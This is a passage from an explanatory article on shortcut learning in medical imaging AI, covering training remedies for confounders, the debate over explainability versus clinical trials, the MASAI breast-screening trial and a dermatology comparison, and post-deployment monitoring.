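Rebalancing did almost as well as the best methods, even though sex could still be predicted from the rebalanced model's disease features more accurately than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Here too, a network encodes a variable but relies on it much less than the encoding suggests.

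Distance correlation hardly helped by itself, probably because effusion and sex were related in the training data. Features that predicted both correctly had to be related too, so the penalty counted against them. Rebalancing removes this conflict. But the explanation is incomplete, because mutual information worked without rebalancing. Mutual information did take much longer to train, at 52 minutes compared with 2 for rebalancing.

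Separation helped more on retinal scans, where the confounder was an artificial filter. When the researchers reversed the link between the filter and the disease, the AUC was 0.74 for the ordinary network, 0.90 with rebalancing, and 0.98 with rebalancing and distance correlation. The methods made little difference when the link in training was below about 90 percent.

All these methods need the confounder's value for every training image. Hospitals record a patient's sex, but they seldom list which X-rays show a drain. Each experiment also had only one known confounder, and Müller and Berens warn that a network can switch to another shortcut after the first is removed. They did not compare the networks with clinicians.

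### Learning from a related disease

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tried to avoid the shortcut by limiting what the network could learn from the confounded data. They studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. In one experiment, all the patients with heart failure in the training data were at least 63 years old, and all those without it were younger.

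The researchers first trained a network on two large public X-ray collections, then on pneumonia in the Michigan patients, where the diagnosis was not linked to age. They froze its features and used the confounded heart failure data only to train the last layer. Pneumonia and heart failure can both involve fluid in the lungs, so features learned for one may help detect the other.

On test patients whose age was unrelated to heart failure, the AUC rose from 0.66 with ordinary training to 0.84. Much of the gain came before the pneumonia step, since using the public collections and a frozen network had already raised the AUC to 0.78. The test set had only 111 patients, and the 95 percent confidence intervals were wide (0.54 to 0.77 for the AUC of 0.66, and 0.73 to 0.92 for the AUC of 0.84). At least two clinicians reviewed each patient to supply the labels, but the study did not compare clinicians'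 performance with the network's.

The method reduced reliance on the confounder but did not eliminate it. When sex was the confounder, the final network's scores predicted heart failure with an AUC of 0.73 and the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.84. The frozen features evidently still contained information about sex, and the last layer used it. In another test with an artificial image filter, the method lost most of its benefit for the easier shortcuts when the pneumonia data were also strongly confounded.

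### Learning from a specialist teacher

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, used a small set of unconfounded images to guide training on a larger confounded set. They trained a "teacher" network on the small set, about a fifth of the data. A "student" network then learned from the remaining images while also matching the teacher's predictions:

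loss = error in the diagnosis + sum over layers of *D*(student's prediction, teacher's prediction)

Here *D* is the same kind of divergence as in the proof by Hooper and colleagues. The researchers attached small classifiers along both networks to get a prediction from each layer, because shortcuts appear at different depths. Noise spread across the image made a network overconfident in its earliest layers, while a small square did so only in later layers.

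They planted these cues in chest X-rays and skin images and measured how much the detection rate differed between images that followed the training pattern and images that broke it. When every diseased X-ray in training had a square in a fixed place, the difference was 100 percentage points for an ordinarily trained network and 8 for the student. When the cue was noise, the differences were 100 and 38 points. A network trained without planted cues had differences of 2 and 13 points.

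The teacher's images lacked the planted cues but may have contained others. The X-ray task was to detect pneumothorax in CheXpert, where drains often accompany the disease, so a teacher could pass on the shortcut of looking for drains. A hospital can remove only the cues it knows about or can exclude by collecting the images differently. These comparisons were only between networks, so they provide no evidence of clinician-level accuracy.

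### When the confounder and the diagnosis coincide

Most remedies that use only the confounded data fail when the confounder predicts the diagnosis perfectly, as it did in the COVID-19 collections. A network that recognizes the collection and a network that recognizes the disease then give the same answers on every training image, so the diagnostic loss can't favor the second.

Rebalancing depends on having images that break the link between the confounder and the diagnosis. If 5 percent of the images do, each has to count 19 times to balance the rest. If 1 percent do, each has to count 99 times, and the network may memorize them. If none do, rebalancing is impossible, and separating the features would remove the diagnosis along with the confounder. The comparison by Boland and colleagues includes two standard methods that give more weight to difficult groups or misclassified images when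 the link holds in 95 percent of images or fewer, but not when it holds in all of them.

CutMix is an exception. It replaces part of each training image with a patch from another and needs no information about the confounder. When a small square appeared at random places on every diseased X-ray, CutMix reduced the difference in detection rates from 99 to 13 percentage points. Some patches presumably covered the square, so the network had to learn something else. CutMix had almost no effect when the confounder was noise across the whole image.

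The other remedies need information from outside the confounded labels:

| Remedy | What developers need | If confounder and diagnosis coincide perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Location penalties or disease outlines | Expert masks | Can work if the cue lies outside the mask |
| Mapping tissue first | Tissue outlines, including some from each new scanner | Can work if the map omits the cue |
| Rebalancing | The confounder's value for every image | Fails, with no exceptions to repeat |
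| Separating features | The confounder's value for every image | Fails, because the diagnosis disappears too |
| Pretraining on a related disease | Labels for that disease without the same link | Helped in part with age and sex |
| Specialist teacher | A small set of images without the shortcut | Helped with planted cues, less so with noise |

An expert's outline is one source of this information, and its advantage is that it can exclude a shortcut nobody has identified. But pretraining and the specialist teacher also helped without any instruction about where a doctor looks, and KnoBo got its information from radiologists' reports. When a confounder is known and the data include some exceptions to it, rebalancing takes less effort than any of these methods. In the effusion experiment, it worked almost as well as the best alternative.

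## Clinical trials and the argument over whether the route matters

A hospital considering a diagnostic model rarely knows the full route by which it reaches its answers. Audits find some of the cues a model uses and miss others, and several of the training remedies work only against confounders that developers already know about. Researchers disagree about what the hospital should require. Some want evidence that the model reaches its answers in an acceptable way before anyone uses it on patients. Others would accept a model that nobody understands if rigorous studies show that patients do well.

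*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviewed 44 papers on AI systems that support medical decisions. Seventeen of them made explainability a general condition of use, and 27 did not. Ten of those 27 said the need for it could depend on circumstances such as the risk to the patient. Only two of the 44 papers dealt specifically with medical imaging.

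### The case for judging models by results

Freyer and colleagues credit the philosopher Alex John London with introducing, in 2019, the best-known argument against requiring models to be explainable. London points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and when London wrote, it was still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. He argues that it would be a double standard to require explanations of how models work but not of how drugs work.

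London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London would therefore have developers state exactly which task a model is for, test it on several datasets and compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy after adopting it.

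The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi has a different objection to explanations, which is that doctors may trust them too much. In a 2020 talk summarized in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cited a study in which participants were less likely to notice a model's obvious errors when they could see the formula behind its answers. In Ghassemi's own research, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI system, but it influenced them about as much as it did novices. In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanations of single predictions are unreliable and that people should rely on validation instead.

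Babic and colleagues took the same side that year. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports their warning that explanations produced after the fact give doctors only an "ersatz understanding" of a model. Later work on imaging has mostly supported this view. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a 2022 study that found saliency maps too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions. In April 2026, the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still described explanation methods as unstable and often unfaithful to the model's logic.

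### The case for examining the route first

DeGrave and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their COVID-19 networks. They wrote that explainable AI "should be seen as a prerequisite to clinical deployment", because a shortcut that also works at other hospitals can pass an external test. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), Cinà, Röber and colleagues likewise think clinical validation alone can't prevent a loss of control over medical AI, and they call explainable AI the main tool against it.

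The two sides are partly talking about different uses of explanations. DeGrave and colleagues used them to find out how their networks behaved in general, and Ghassemi supports using them to audit models for flaws and biases. Ghassemi criticizes asking doctors to rely on an explanation of one patient's result, which DeGrave and colleagues did not do. The two sides still disagree about whether a hospital should refuse a model that has done well in trials because nobody has established how it reaches its answers.

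Freyer and colleagues report several replies to London, including that the evidence for an AI system's performance is more likely to be confounded than that for a drug. This was true of the COVID-19 networks, but confounding is a reason to distrust weak tests, and London asks for strong ones.

Doctors can often say something useful about how they reached a decision, and another reply is that opaque models cannot. But London notes that people also make up reasons afterward. The radiologists who detected cancer in half a second could not even say where in the breast it was.

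A more serious weakness in the comparison with drugs is that a diagnostic model might work differently when a hospital buys a new scanner, whereas a drug's effect doesn't depend on the scanner. A trial therefore supports a more lasting conclusion about a drug than about a model, unless there is reason to think the model's cues will stay reliable.

Some philosophers accept that after-the-fact explanations are poor but conclude that hospitals should use only models designed to be understandable. For medical images, the obvious candidate is the concept bottleneck model, but its structure does not guarantee that it reaches its answers by an acceptable route.

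### What the MASAI trial found

The best outcome evidence comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

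The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, provides the figures for cancers found at screening.

| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
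| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44.2 percent. This means that about 88 percent of the exams had one reader instead of two, not counting extra readings to settle disagreements.

The trial did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be somewhat higher with AI. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, and the interval's upper limit, an 18 percent increase, is just below that.

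The higher sensitivity also needs careful reading. Here, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 0.805

Finding more cancers raises this figure even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Standard screening might have found most of the other additional cancers at a later round, and some might never have caused harm. Still, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, though the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

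MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with pairs of radiologists who did not, so it did not measure whether the software alone was as accurate as a clinician. ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial in the same review, tested this by having the software and radiologists read the same women's mammograms. The software alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

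### What a trial can reveal about shortcuts

These results don't directly show how the software reached its scores. They would have been the same whether the scores depended on specks of calcium, on the texture of the surrounding tissue, or partly on the mammography machine.

But a trial does protect patients against shortcuts that fail at its sites while it is running. Randomization gives both groups similar patients and machines, so if the software had relied on a cue that was misleading in Sweden, the AI group would probably have had fewer cancers detected or more interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was also consistent across ages and levels of breast density, so the average is less likely to have concealed a failure in one of those groups.

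A trial can also expose shortcuts that raise a model's score on an external test. The invented drain detector, for example, can score well on old X-rays from other hospitals, but in a trial it would mostly alert doctors to patients they had already treated, who would gain nothing from the alert. A trial that measures benefit to patients is therefore a much stronger test than the external datasets that DeGrave and colleagues had in mind.

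A trial that aims only to show that care gets no worse is less demanding, because a useless program could pass if the radiologists working with it compensated for its mistakes. That is an unlikely explanation for MASAI's result, because cancer detection rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51) even though most exams were read by one radiologist instead of two.

Trials can even support the use of a signal that radiologists have not recognized. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, software used mammograms that had been read as negative to select women at high risk of breast cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the women who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". Requiring hospitals to explain the software's choices first could have delayed this benefit. However, the software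 had selected all the women being compared, so the result shows that MRI helped them but does not establish whether the software chose better than a simpler rule based on age or breast density would have.

### Dermatologists and models on 1,117 cases

Most diagnostic models have not been through such a trial, so hospitals must judge them by tests on stored images. A study published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026 examined whether AI still matches doctors on such tests when the cases are closer to everyday practice. Anriot and colleagues directly compared the accuracy of three AI systems with that of 652 physicians on 1,117 skin lesions. Each case included an ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image and information about the patient.

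The main task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories. The table combines figures from McNulty's *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (2026) and HealthDay (2026).

| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, a foundation model, with images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm with additional photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
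| All physicians, average | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Older convolutional neural network | 56.7% |

The most experienced physicians outperformed every model, though the best model was two points behind. The older network did worse than every group of physicians, even though networks of that generation had matched dermatologists in earlier tests. This suggests that matching dermatologists on a selected set of images was a poor guide to performance on a broader mix of cases.

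The order changed when the task was only to decide whether a lesion was benign or malignant. McNulty gives a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for the image-only model and 0.65 for the physicians. The model correctly cleared 94 percent of benign lesions, so its sensitivity must have been about 2 × 0.82 − 0.94 = 0.70, meaning it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. The physicians raised more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and the most experienced had the best sensitivity. Which reader is better therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to remove a harmless mole.

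Anriot and colleagues did not test which cues the models used. They suspect that the extra photographs made PanDerm less accurate because it had trained on close-ups, while the test photographs were taken from farther away. Many of the cancers that both versions missed were on the hands and feet, which may be rare in public training data. Either difference between the training and test images could explain errors without the model using a shortcut.

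The study is a limited guide to practice. The physicians read images instead of examining patients, and the researchers deliberately included rare and atypical tumors. Most of the physicians were French, and few of the patients had dark skin.

### When conditions change after the trial

London discusses a network that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. London argues that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use it for another purpose. But if a hospital gradually began to use the score to decide who needed intensive care, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had made the prediction correct. To foresee this, a doctor would need to know the reason for the low scores, not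 just the model's accuracy.

New scanners can cause the same kind of problem, as the device signatures in photoacoustic images suggest. The software may change too. MASAI used Transpara version 1.7. In the retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. Under MASAI's rules, the newer version would have sent about half as many of these cancers to a single reader. The trial did not test this apparent improvement, and the newer version was no better on interval cancers (44.5 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for version 1.7).

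Larger trials test models under more conditions. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the EDITH trial, which has just begun recruiting, will invite nearly 700,000 women. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial has 30 sites. A shortcut that works at one site has more chances to fail across 30, but the trial can't test AI on equipment that hospitals will buy after it ends.

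Monitoring could fill this gap, but in breast screening it is slow. Suppose a new scanner raised the rate of interval cancers by half, from 1.55 to 2.33 per 1,000 women. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the standard approximate formula gives the number of women needed as

*n* = (1.96√*p*₀ + 0.84√*p*₁)² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² ≈ 23,000

Here *p*₀ is the old rate (0.00155) and *p*₁ is the new rate (0.00233). The hospital would also have to wait up to two years for the cancers to appear.

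A hospital can get a faster warning by tracking how often the model raises an alarm, but a change in that rate can have different causes. In 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them with pneumothorax, the invented drain detector, with its hit rate of 0.60 and false alarm rate of 0.10, flags 60 + 90 = 150. If the hospital starts taking half of its pneumothorax X-rays before inserting the drain, and the hit rate for that half falls to 0.10, the overall hit rate drops to 0.35 and the detector flags 35 + 90 = 125. If pneumothorax instead became half as common, the detector would flag 30 + 95 = 125. The alarm count is the same in both cases, but in the first the detector misses 65 of the 100 patients with pneumothorax, up from 40.

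A hospital that knew about the drain shortcut could check untreated patients separately and would notice the problem after a few dozen cases. Even partial knowledge of the route therefore makes monitoring more effective. It can't replace monitoring, because a model that uses genuine signs can also fail when those signs look different, as the white blood cell models did when the color of the cells changed.

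How much a hospital needs to know about how a model reaches its answers depends partly on how soon the hospital learns that an answer was wrong. A radiologist who reviews every X-ray can catch a missed pneumothorax the same day, so good monitoring can make up for much of what the hospital doesn't know about the model. In cancer screening, the correct answer may take years to emerge, and a shortcut that stopped working could affect thousands of patients before anyone noticed.
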